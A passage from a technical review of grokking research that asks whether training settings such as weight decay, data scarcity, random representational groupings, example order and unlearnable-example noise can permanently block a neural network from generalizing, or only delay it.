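Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, a different researcher from the Varma of the efficiency theory, arrived at an explicit formula for this. In 210 runs of a small transformer on addition modulo 97, almost no network generalized when weight decay was below about 0.016, and 90–100% did between 0.1 and 2. That looks like a threshold. However, Verma then estimated where it should lie, on the assumption that a network generalizes once weight decay has taken its weight norm 99% of the way down to its final level:

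threshold ≈ 4.6 / (*η* × *κ* × *T*)

Here *T* is the length of training in epochs, and *κ* is a constant that reflects how fast the optimizer shrinks the weights in practice. Verma measured *κ* as 18.6 in one run. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 epochs, the threshold is 0.0124, within the margin of error of the observed one. With 200,000 epochs it would be 0.00124. On this account, any positive weight decay would exceed the threshold if training ran long enough, so a developer could rely on the threshold only if nobody trained the network for longer. Verma calls the calculation a consistency check rather than a derivation, which seems right because *κ* varied between random starting points, and only three of five gave a threshold in the observed range.

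The threshold also varies widely between studies. Kataria puts it at about 1.0 for MLPs, while Verma found about 0.05 for an MLP on a similar task, 0.037 for an older type of network called an LSTM, and 0.014 for a newer type called Mamba. The two studies differ in batch size, depth and training length, so the twentyfold gap between their MLP results is not a contradiction. But a developer could not take a safe value from one study and use it in another system.

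Removing weight decay altogether is no more dependable: the experiments on corrupted labels described below add more networks that generalized without any.

### Strong weight decay

Too much weight decay abruptly stops a network from learning its training data, instead of blocking only generalization. In the table above, doubling weight decay from 0.001, the best value, to 0.002 left the MLP unable to fit its training data at all. The equivalent happened in Verma's transformers at a weight decay of 10, where all the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine) ended up doing exactly the same thing. The safe range also depends on the network's size. A weight decay of 1.0 worked reliably for a network with 0.82 million weights, but one with 85 million collapsed by epoch 3,000.

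This is the outcome that Liu and colleagues called confusion, and a network in that state is useless.

Strong weight decay can also undo generalization late in training. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, long after the networks had learned the rule, and four of them lost it. In the run Verma examined most closely, held-out accuracy ended at 46%. All five networks with the weakest decay among the 20, 0.1, kept the rule. Whether a network lost the rule depended on its random starting point, which makes the effect hard to use deliberately to block generalization.

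### Depth and architecture

One result in Manir and Rupa's study looks like a way to block generalization by design. Two-layer MLPs generalized in four of five runs, while four-layer MLPs failed in all five. Eight-layer networks generalized in three of five runs, with the help of extra connections that let signals skip layers.

The four-layer networks were another case of confusion. Manir and Rupa at first suggest that these networks had become stuck in a memorized solution, but they record no step at which the networks reached 99% training accuracy, and in a later experiment with the same configuration they conclude that weight decay was too strong for the network to memorize. When they made the four-layer network wider, raised its learning rate and cut its weight decay to a quarter, all five runs generalized, after a delay of about 46,000 steps.

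Other design choices only changed how quickly networks generalized. With each architecture at its best weight decay, transformers took 1.9 times as long as MLPs. The activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input, made a larger difference. In a comparison of two common functions, networks with ReLU took 4.3 times as long as networks with GELU. Both generalized when their weights had shrunk to almost the same average size, so the function seems to affect how quickly they get there. These choices would not be much use for blocking generalization, because a factor of four is small next to the effects of data and weight decay, and the slower networks eventually learn the same rule.

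### Less data, and wrong data

According to the efficiency theory, a network should generalize only if its training set is larger than a critical size. Kataria's sweep could not test this because it never used less than 30% of the examples. Within the range it covered, networks trained on less data took longer to generalize.

In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks trained on 30% of the sums generalized at around epoch 10,000, while those trained on 10% or 20% were still memorizing after 40,000 epochs. If less data only delayed generalization, extending the formula below 30% would put it at about epoch 94,000 for 10% of the sums and about epoch 23,000 for 20%. The 10% run was therefore too short to tell whether generalization was only delayed. The 20% result is mild evidence for a real switch, because a mere delay should have ended within the run. This calculation is rough, as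 it applies a formula for MLPs to a transformer and extrapolates beyond the data.

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the data as well as the quantity. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the answers in the training set with random ones. The rule for addition doesn't give these wrong answers, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them. This lets researchers measure memorization and generalization separately in the same network.

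In one set of runs the networks trained on half of all the sums, with 35% of the answers corrupted:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | the rule and the wrong answers |
| 5 | between 65% and 100% | near 100% | the rule and some of the wrong answers |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | only the rule |
| 20 | falls to chance | rises, then falls to chance | the rule at first, then nothing |

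With a weight decay of 15, the network gave the correct sum even for training examples that were labeled with a wrong one. It memorized the errors at first and dropped them after it had generalized. At 20, the weights kept shrinking until the network could do nothing. Dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect to moderate weight decay in the simplest networks. A third technique, batch normalization, reduced the activity of the neurons that held the memorized errors but left those neurons in place. In the terms used for dangerous abilities, it suppressed the errors instead of removing them as weight decay did.

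The first row of the table matters most to a developer who wants to block generalization, because that network learned to add even though it had no explicit regularization and one-third of its training data was wrong.

Doshi and colleagues found that when the data was very scarce or mostly corrupted, some networks only memorized, with accuracy near 100% in training and at chance on held-out sums. Such networks may well be stable, since a general rule would explain little of the data, but each of these runs lasted only 2,000 steps. Stronger weight decay let networks generalize from less data. This seems to conflict with the prediction of Varma and colleagues that the strength of weight decay does not affect the critical dataset size. In runs this short, however, stronger weight decay may only have made the networks generalize sooner.

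A developer who tried to block a rule by corrupting the data would have to corrupt most of the training answers, and the model would repeat the corrupted answers.

#### Cutting out the rule

The researchers also ran a more direct experiment on the same networks. The neurons that carry the rule for addition have weights that rise and fall in a regular wave, so the researchers ranked all the neurons by regularity. They then deleted neurons one at a time from a network that had learned both the rule and the errors. Deleting the least regular neurons first removed the wrong answers and kept the rule, while deleting the most regular first had the opposite effect.

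This second case is close to what a developer might hope for, a trained network with its general ability removed. However, accuracy also fell on the training examples with correct answers, because the network had been using the rule for those. It mainly retained the wrong answers it had memorized. If this is typical, deleting a rule after training would not leave a useful table of facts, because a network that has the rule can produce those facts without memorizing them.

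### Changing the shape of the representations

Other experiments alter the network's internal representations, the numbers its hidden layers compute for each example. In a layer with 128 neurons, each example is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the training set is a cloud of points. The cloud may spread evenly in many directions or lie mostly along a few.

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, measures this with an effective dimensionality:

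effective dimensionality = (Σ*μ*)² / Σ*μ*²

where each *μ* is the variance of the cloud along one of its main directions. If four directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the result is 4² / 4 = 4. If one direction has all the variance, it is 1. Kazanskii then added a penalty to the training loss equal to all the variance outside the largest few directions, for example outside the top 16. This pushes the network to represent its examples in a flatter cloud.

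The penalty sped up generalization much more in MLPs than in transformers. Without it, an MLP trained on 30% of the sums in addition modulo 97 took 362,000 steps on average to generalize. (One of the five runs had not generalized by step 500,000 and is included in the average as 500,000.) With the best penalty settings, the average fell to about 7,000 steps, which is 52 times faster. Transformers went from 66,000 steps to 33,000.

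At the highest penalty strengths, some networks did not generalize at all. The penalty's starting point also mattered. MLPs learning addition generalized fastest when the penalty began at step 2,000. They took an average of 22,000 steps when it began at step 500 and 25,500 when it began at step 16,000, though even the slowest average was 14 times faster than with no penalty.

In transformers, a few settings appear slower than the baseline. One of them, which kept the top 16 directions, averaged 137,000 steps against the baseline's 66,000, and four of its five runs generalized. The reported average and spread only make sense if the failed run counted as 500,000 steps. In that case, the other four averaged about 46,000 steps, which is faster than the baseline. The penalty therefore sped up most of these networks and occasionally made one fail, which makes it a poor way to block generalization.

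Having representations that occupy few dimensions also isn't enough for a network to generalize. In the MLPs without the penalty, the effective dimensionality of the deepest layer had halved by about step 15,000 to 25,000, hundreds of thousands of steps before most of them learned the rule. A developer might try the reverse penalty, rewarding the network for spreading its representations out. Kazanskii's penalty only pushes towards fewer dimensions, so we can't tell from it whether the reverse would block generalization.

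### Grouping examples by the wrong features

The most successful blocks in this literature come from two papers by Gunner Levi Howe, both from July 2026. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums in addition modulo 97. An extra term in the loss asked the network to give similar representations to examples in the same group and different ones to examples in different groups. Howe calls this a representational prior. The strength and form of the extra term stayed the same, and only the choice of groups changed. A companion paper, Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, added two more kinds of group:

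| Examples in the same group | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum, *a* + *b* | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference, *a* − *b* | 14 of 15 |
| Mirror pairs, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 | 15 of 15 |
| Same size bands, such as 23 + 58 and 27 + 51 | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for an addition task but did almost no harm, probably because a network can represent differences with the same sines and cosines it uses for sums. It cannot easily build size bands from them, and it can only memorize random groups. Howe concludes that the effect of grouping depends on whether the groups require the same features as the rule.

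With random groups at full strength, held-out accuracy was 2% or less, compared with about 1% for guessing. The networks still fit their training data, but took 10,000 to 15,000 epochs instead of the usual few hundred. This block passes the first of the three tests, and the developer doesn't have to reduce or damage the data. Because the groups are random, the developer also doesn't need to know the rule or anything else about the subject.

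The block may still only delay generalization for a very long time. Some of the networks with size bands had substantial held-out accuracy by the end of training, and Howe describes that block as pushing the transition far beyond that point rather than destroying it. The experiments also don't show whether a developer could scramble one subject and spare the others, because no network had a second task to learn.

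#### Holding the weights large

As a side effect, the extra loss term doubled or tripled the weight norm. To test whether this explained the results, Howe recorded the weight norms of networks trained with the correct groups, then forced networks trained without groups to match them throughout training. None of these 15 networks generalized. They assigned such high probability to their memorized answers that the loss produced almost no gradient to change them.

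In the second paper, Howe held the norm constant at each of several values. Networks generalized fastest at a norm of about 45, and each additional 10 multiplied the training time needed by at least 31. If a network took 1,000 epochs to generalize at 45, it would take at least 31,000 at 55 and nearly a million at 65. A higher norm still only delays generalization, but the delay grows so steeply that it could exceed any affordable training run.

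A high weight norm has two weaknesses as a safeguard. When Howe combined it with the correct groups, which hint at the structure of the task, each additional 10 in the norm multiplied the delay before generalization by only 1.22, so the hint cancelled nearly all of the norm's effect. Most of the networks also lacked layer normalization, a standard component of language models that rescales the signals inside a network. Howe left it out deliberately because it loosens the connection between the size of the weights and what the network does. Large weights might therefore delay generalization much less in a language model.

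### The order of the examples

Groups that encode the right structure work best early in training. Howe used the correct groups for only the first 2,000 of 50,000 epochs and then removed them. All ten networks generalized, typically 2.7 times faster than with ordinary training. When the groups were kept throughout, eight of ten networks generalized, and the speed-up was only 1.25 times. Using the groups for 2,000 epochs helped less when they were introduced at epoch 2,000. Brief early use can evidently affect the rest of training. The important experiment for blocking generalization would be to use random groups early and then remove them, but Howe tested these windows only with the correct groups.

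The order of training examples can determine whether a network generalizes. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using about 300,000 examples, or 0.3% of all possible pairs. Every network saw the same examples equally often. With standard training, which reshuffles the examples every epoch, held-out accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With each of two fixed orders, it reached 99.5%, at epochs 487 and 659. One of these was a random order repeated every epoch. LeDoux designed another order to work against the arithmetic rule, and it suppressed learning entirely.

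LeDoux's explanation is that each training step moves the weights and so changes the effect of the next step. These effects cancel out over time when the order is random and add up when it repeats. Whether or not this is the full explanation, the result is a problem for attempts to block generalization by limiting data, because one network learned almost nothing from a small dataset while another learned the whole rule from the same data. If the finding holds on other tasks, the critical dataset size depends on the training method as well as the data.

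Teaching easy examples before hard ones seems to matter less. LeDoux cites thousands of experiments by Wu and colleagues (2021), who found only marginal benefits from such curricula when the data is clean and training runs to completion. Mixing tasks does not obviously change the effect of weight decay. Yongzhong Xu (2026), whose work Verma discusses, trained networks on several modular tasks together and again found that weight decay governed the speed of learning, which was fast at 0.5 and above and slow at 0.3 and below. Kazanskii mentions GrokTransfer, a method that speeds up grokking by reusing a weaker model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol.

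### Which settings are switches

| Change | Effect on generalization | Switch or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Less training data | Longer wait down to 30% of examples | Probably a switch below the critical size |
| Weaker weight decay | Longer wait, in rough proportion | Delay |
| Much stronger weight decay | Network fails on its training data too | Switch, to confusion |
| Lower learning rate | Longer wait | Delay |
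| Width, architecture, activation function | Modest change in speed | Delay |
| Larger weights | Wait grows exponentially | Delay, possibly longer than any practical run |
| Random groups or size bands | 34 of 35 runs blocked for 50,000 epochs | Unresolved |
| Mostly corrupted answers | Pure memorizing for 2,000 steps | Probably a switch, with useless answers |
| Order of examples | Same data gives 0.30% or 99.5% | Unresolved |

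Delaying generalization might be enough if the developer controlled all future training. It gives little protection once someone else has the weights and the data, because that person can change the setting back. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* demonstrates this for the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. Raising it again at any point in training made networks generalize. Someone with the weights and data could also use methods that speed up grokking, such as Kazanskii's penalty.

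All of these settings also depend on the network memorizing first, which doesn't happen on some tasks. Howe trained networks on a small artificial grammar in which the verb had to agree with its subject. Their held-out accuracy reached about 90% by epoch 500, then fell to about 73%. The rule was easier to learn than the individual sentences. Prolonging memorization cannot block such a rule, because the network learns it before memorization begins.

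## Small networks: whether a memorizing state lasts

Blocking generalization is only useful if the network keeps memorizing as training continues. Most of the runs described so far stopped at a fixed cut-off, so they don't show what the network would have done next. Some researchers have trained for hundreds of times longer, and others have changed the training method or the data partway through. Continuing on the same data shows whether memorizing is stable without interference, while changing the data shows how easily someone could end it.

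### Softmax collapse

In small networks trained without weight decay, learning sometimes stops altogether. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this to rounding errors in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's logits into probabilities. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The researchers call the failure softmax collapse, and it happens in four steps:

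1. After reaching perfect training accuracy, the network keeps scaling up its logits to lower its loss. In a three-layer network without constant terms, making every weight 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger (1.1³ = 1.331). The weight updates soon point mostly in this direction, especially in the output layer.
2. As the logits grow, so does the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. With a lead of 17, a wrong answer adds only *e*^(−17), or about 0.00000004, to the sum for every 1 that the right answer adds.
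3. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits of a number, so adding something that small to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0.
4. The training signal for the right answer is its probability minus 1, which is now also 0. The wrong answers still produce a faint signal, but it is not enough for the network to learn the rule.

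Prieto and colleagues tested the last step directly. Starting at epoch 6,000, they removed the signal from the right answers in a network that would otherwise have generalized, and it stopped learning. This method deliberately blocks generalization, but a developer could get much the same result by ending the training run.

How much a network learns before it collapses depends on its training data. An MLP trained on 40% of the sums in addition modulo 113 collapsed before its held-out accuracy changed. On larger training sets, which are harder to memorize, the network had begun to generalize when the collapse stopped it.

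#### Repairs

The simplest repair is higher precision. With 64-bit numbers the lead has to reach about 37 instead of 17, so the collapse comes later and the network gets further. But the logits keep growing, and with 40% of the sums the MLP still failed to generalize. van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, ran into the same limit with an 18-layer image classifier, whose logits outgrew both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic within a million steps. (They had left out the normalization that usually keeps the signals in such a network within range.)

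Replacing the softmax works better. The substitute that Prieto and colleagues designed, StableMax, uses a function that grows in a straight line instead of exponentially:

*s*(*x*) = *x* + 1 if *x* ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − *x*) if *x* < 0

If the right answer has a logit of 17 and a wrong one has a logit of 0, the wrong answer now adds 1/18 as much to the sum as the right one, which is far too much for rounding to erase. With this change and no weight decay, MLPs generalized on three standard tasks while their weight norms rose substantially.

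The researchers also removed the cause of the growth, with an optimizer called ⊥Grad. It subtracts from each update the part that only makes the weights larger:

∇⊥*L* = ∇*L* − (*θ*·∇*L* / *θ*·*θ*) *θ*

Here *θ* is the list of all the weights and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The remaining part of the gradient is at right angles to the weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without memorizing first. Weight decay works against the same growth, which would explain why it so reliably makes networks generalize.

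In these experiments, leaving out weight decay blocked generalization only because of how computers round numbers. Retraining the network with a different loss function would avoid the block. A network that has already collapsed can also recover. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with starting weights 100 times their usual size, almost every example was in collapse from the beginning. Weight decay shrank the weights until the collapse eased, and test accuracy then jumped.

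Softmax collapse does not explain every network that keeps memorizing. It cannot happen with squared error, the loss in some of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, because outputs that overshoot their targets increase that loss. Yet networks with more than one hidden layer still failed to generalize with squared error and no weight decay. Collapse is also unlikely in a language model that reads its training text only once, since its loss stays well above zero. When Prieto and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 Small this way, StableMax lowered its top-five accuracy (how often the correct word was among its top five guesses) from 60% to 52%, so rounding errors were evidently not limiting its accuracy.

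### Waiting for millions of epochs

Varma and colleagues ran some of the longest experiments on networks with weight decay. They trained 200 small transformers on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113, slightly more than their estimate of the critical dataset size. Near that size, training might settle on a mixture of memorizing sums and applying the rule. In this outcome, which they call semi-grokking, held-out accuracy rises late and only partway. At least six of the 200 networks ended in this state. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

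The held-out accuracy of one network, trained on 1,532 sums, rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for another 10 million epochs, and then rose to 100%. Anyone who had stopped the run after 5 million epochs would have wrongly concluded that the network could only memorize.

Given these runs, Nanda and colleagues probably stopped too early when they trained networks on 20% of the same table. Those networks were still memorizing after 40,000 epochs, which looked like mild evidence for a real switch, but they had about 2,550 sums, more than any of the 200 networks here. The formula in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* underestimates training time when data is this scarce. If a network takes 10,000 epochs to generalize from 30% of the table, the formula predicts about 65,000 epochs for 12%, but the network with 12% (1,532 sums) took 18 million.

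Some of the 200 networks never generalized at all. Varma and colleagues guess that many of these would have generalized at least partly with more training.

#### A trap built on purpose

A network can also get stuck because every route to a better solution first raises the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, created this situation. Their network had only 170 weights and was linear (it could only scale and add its inputs), so they could calculate every state in which it might get stuck. The data had two features, one slightly stronger than the other. Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network with so much regularization that it kept only the stronger feature. They then reduced the regularization enough that learning both features would give a lower loss.

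At that level, a network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The trapped network kept only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other.

Ordinary training moves downhill, so only randomness can carry a network over the barrier. The randomness comes from calculating each update on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. If *τ* is the average time to escape, *B* the batch size and *η* the learning rate, then

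ln *τ* = ln *τ*₀ + *k* × *B*/*η*

where *τ*₀ is a constant and *k* depends on the height of the barrier. The researchers varied the learning rate and found that the escape times fit this line closely. The time therefore grows exponentially. If a network takes 100 × *τ*₀ to escape, doubling the batch size raises this to 10,000 × *τ*₀.

Ersoy and Wiesner point out that this could be used to suppress grokking as well as to speed it up. But the trap is long-lived, not permanent, and anyone can get the network out of it by continuing training with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. The trapped network also lacked a feature rather than having memorized anything, since a linear network this small cannot memorize. Batch noise cannot explain the 18-million-epoch run, because Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every update.

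#### Too Big to Think

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a memorizing state that outlasted 1.5 million training steps. They trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, and withheld four of the 200 possible expressions: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest network, with about 1,500 weights, answered all four correctly. Networks with about 5,300, 20,000 and 10.6 million weights learned the other 196 expressions but failed on the withheld ones.

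The smallest network had not learned arithmetic in general. On problems involving numbers from 10 to 19, it got none of the additions and fewer than 5% of the subtractions right. But unlike the larger networks, it could solve the problems missing from its own table.

The researchers then trained the largest network for about 24 hours to see whether it would generalize late. It never answered a withheld expression correctly, and they concluded that memorizing had become a stable state that more training would not end.

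The settings of this run weaken that conclusion because they applied very little weight decay. The learning rate was 0.000001 and the weight decay 0.1, so weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about one ten-millionth per step, or about 14% over 1.5 million steps. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, it does that in 150 epochs, and their networks needed around 10,000 epochs to generalize. Barron and White would have had to train for about 100 million steps to apply as much weight decay as those 10,000 epochs did.

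Memorizing could still be the stable outcome here for a different reason, since 196 training examples may have been below the network's critical dataset size. One run with four test questions is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Anti-grokking: losing the rule on the same data

Some networks generalize and then get worse at it, even though their training data stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call this anti-grokking. (Tian and colleagues use the same word for networks that never generalize.) In their main experiment, Prakash and Martin trained an MLP without weight decay to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

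Prakash and Martin's figures show a smaller loss than the collapse back to chance they describe. Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, not 50%. In addition modulo 113, average held-out accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, where guessing would give less than 1%.

The rule was also still in the addition network's weights. The network relied mainly on three values of *k*, just as Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five. At the peak, these three values accounted for 89% of the signal in the layer that represents the input numbers. After the collapse they accounted for only 12%, but they were still the strongest components, and their effect on the network's output had grown. Interference from other signals had suppressed the rule without removing it.

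Prakash and Martin connect the collapse with a few weights that become abnormally large. A very similar experiment by van den Beemt and colleagues suggests why this might happen, although they do not discuss anti-grokking. They also trained an MLP on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps with squared error, and its accuracy also deteriorated. They blame Adam, a very common optimizer, which makes updates larger when gradients have recently been small:

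update = learning rate × average gradient / (√*v* + *δ*)

Here *v* is a running average of the squared gradient, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After millions of steps with almost no error, *v* is close to zero and the updates can become far too large. With the usual *δ* of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can multiply a gradient by up to 100,000. Raising *δ* to 10⁻⁴ limits this to 10, and training stayed stable with that change. Training also stayed stable with AMSGrad, a version of Adam that uses the largest value *v* has reached so far.

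If the same thing happened in Prakash and Martin's networks, anti-grokking is a fault in the optimizer that appears after extreme overtraining. Their run with a weight decay of 0.01 fits this explanation. Weight decay keeps some error in the network's answers, which should stop the gradients from getting so small. The network in that run lost only a little accuracy before levelling off near its peak. Either way, anti-grokking would be a poor way to limit an ability, because the network first gains the full ability and then keeps much of it.

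### Taking data away

In their ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 sums in addition modulo 113, then continued training on a subset of between 390 and 1,494 sums, all of which the networks already got right. They tried seven subset sizes, with ten networks for each. On the smallest subsets, the networks went back to memorizing. Their training accuracy stayed at 100%, but their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero.

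As the efficiency theory predicts, final accuracy depended on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. The researchers repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, training for 100,000 steps on the reduced data. Accuracy also fell in many of these cases, often to nearly 0%.

Ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it and ends up memorizing, is the best evidence that memorizing can be a stable state. A network that has only ever memorized is weaker evidence, because it may not have learned the rule yet.

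With somewhat more data, the outcome depends on where the network starts. After ungrokking, networks kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach 70%. Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same small datasets, networks that started with the rule always ended with lower training loss than networks trained from scratch. At these intermediate sizes, a network trained from scratch may be stuck in a memorizing solution even though a better one that includes part of the rule exists. Someone who could put the network near that better solution might not need more data to bring the ability back.

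Trying to use ungrokking to remove an ability from a finished model has a serious drawback, because the network keeps only the few hundred answers in the subset and loses thousands of others that it used to get right.

#### Giving the data back

The natural next experiment would be to retrain an ungrokked network on the full dataset. Varma and colleagues did not try this, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. The efficiency theory predicts that the rule would come back, because the full dataset is far above the critical size. If ungrokking only suppresses the rule, the network should relearn it faster than a new network would learn it.

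The closest evidence comes from research on warm-starting, which means beginning a training run from already trained weights. Warm-started networks often generalize worse than networks trained from scratch. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* shows that raising the effective learning rate again closes this gap, the same method that made memorizing networks generalize. Early training on too little data might therefore make a network generalize worse for a while, but whoever controls the later training can probably reverse the effect.

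#### Learning from another network

A network that is short of data can also learn from a network that already has a similar rule. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained transformers on 20% of the sums in addition modulo 107, and none generalized within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. The researchers then used distillation, training student networks partly on the correct answers and partly to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had learned only addition modulo 113. These students generalized quickly from the same 20% of the sums, even without weight decay.

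Singh and colleagues say that ordinary training cannot generalize below a critical threshold of about 25% of the table. The network that generalized from 12% of a similar table after 18 million epochs suggests that this threshold partly reflects how long they trained their networks. Either way, a teacher with a related skill made up for the missing data.

They also took a network that had learned addition modulo 113 and continued training it on sums modulo 107. It forgot the old task almost immediately but learned the new rule without the usual long delay. A developer who withholds data on one subject would therefore have to consider which related abilities the model already has and which other models an attacker could use as teachers. Relearning tests on language models measure this kind of recovery for real subjects.

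## Image classifiers built not to generalize

Two lines of research on image classifiers have blocked generalization on purpose, whereas most of the networks described so far failed to generalize by accident or in experiments on why networks generalize at all. The first line protects people's photographs from companies that collect training data without permission, and the second protects a trained model from being used in ways its owner has not allowed. Both directly test whether someone can choose what a network fails to learn, although neither began as a response to dangerous AI.

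### Unlearnable examples

An unlearnable example is a training image with a little added noise that stops a network from learning anything useful from it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, designed the noise for people who post photographs online. They can alter their images once, before uploading them, but have no control over the training, so the noise has to be too faint to see and still change what a network learns.

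Each colour value in a digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the researchers let the noise change each value by at most 8. The usual way to attack a classifier with noise is to make its loss larger. They did the opposite, reasoning that a network learns little from an image it already classifies with almost no error. They searched for the noise with a helper network, using this objective:

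min over *θ* of the average of [ min over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *δ* the noise, *f* the helper network, *θ* the network's weights and *L* the loss. This is a min-min optimization, because the weights and the noise both change to reduce the same loss. The search alternates between them:

1. Train the helper network for a few steps (ten for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) on images with their current noise.
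2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the noise to reduce the loss, keeping every change within the limit.
3. Repeat until the network classifies nearly all the noisy images correctly.

The noise can be different for every image, or the same for all images in a class. Huang and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on clean ones. These are their results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier:

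| Dataset | Trained on clean images | Noise for each image | Noise for each class | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 96% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

Noise made with ResNet-18 also worked against three other types of classifier.

#### A shortcut instead of memorization

A network trained with one noise pattern per class can learn a rule that connects each pattern to a label, instead of memorizing its images one by one. That rule generalizes, even though these networks do very well on their training images and badly on clean ones, as memorizing networks would. Huang and colleagues showed this by adding one class's pattern to clean test images from other classes. When at least 80% of the training images carried the noise, the networks put roughly three-quarters of these test images in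 the pattern's class.

The noise therefore blocks one rule by supplying an easier one. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs unlearnable data using only linear classifiers, which shows how simple the easier rule can be. Under the efficiency theory, the noise probably gives the network a third option that is more efficient than either memorizing the images or learning to recognize the objects. Howe's random groups worked differently, by giving the network no rule to learn.

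Howe's experiments also did not settle whether a developer could block learning of one subject without affecting others. Unlearnable examples make this possible to some extent. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird images in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified almost all clean bird images but did about as well as usual on the other nine classes. In a face-recognition experiment, they added noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in the training set. The network correctly identified those 50 people in only 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

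However, the same network could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned the general features of faces from the other 10,525 people. The noise had kept it from learning to match 50 faces to their names, which is a much narrower ability than telling faces apart.

The noise also has to cover nearly all the data. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, accuracy was about 87%. A network trained on only the clean 20% reached 84%, so adding the protected images raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

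### What weakens the noise

Huang and colleagues tested whether common training methods would undo the effect. Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered versions of its images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as much as 59% when each image had its own noise, but only to 23% when all images in a class shared one pattern. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the small changes to each image that most increase its loss, brought accuracy back to 85%.

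Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed a stronger noise in response. They added a third step to the optimization, which makes it min-min-max. For each candidate noise, the search finds the further small change that raises the loss most, then chooses the noise for which even this worst case has a low loss. They compared the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change in adversarial training | Clean data | Original noise | Stronger noise |
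|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 out of 255 | 92% | 71% | 31% |
| 4 out of 255 | 90% | 89% | 48% |

The stronger noise protects somewhat less against ordinary training but much more against adversarial training. If adversarial training can change images by as much as the noise does, it can cancel the noise completely, so the noise has to be larger than those changes. When Fu and colleagues protected only 80% of the images, the network learned from the protected images again under the strongest adversarial training in their table, reaching 88% accuracy, compared with 79% from the clean images alone.

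#### Networks that already know something

All of these networks started from random weights. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the noise is much less effective on a pretrained network, which has already learned from other images. Li, Xu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images protected with the original noise. It reached 62% accuracy on clean images, compared with 84% after training on unprotected images. A network that started from random weights and trained on the same protected images reached only 16%. With five later kinds of noise, the pretrained network's accuracy ranged from 23% to 83%.

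The researchers then replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. This supports their explanation that a pretrained network already has features that fit the real objects, so the shortcut is no longer the easiest way to get the labels right. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), pretrained networks likewise got around every kind of noise compared. Keeping the early pretrained layers fixed weakened the protection more than keeping the later ones fixed.

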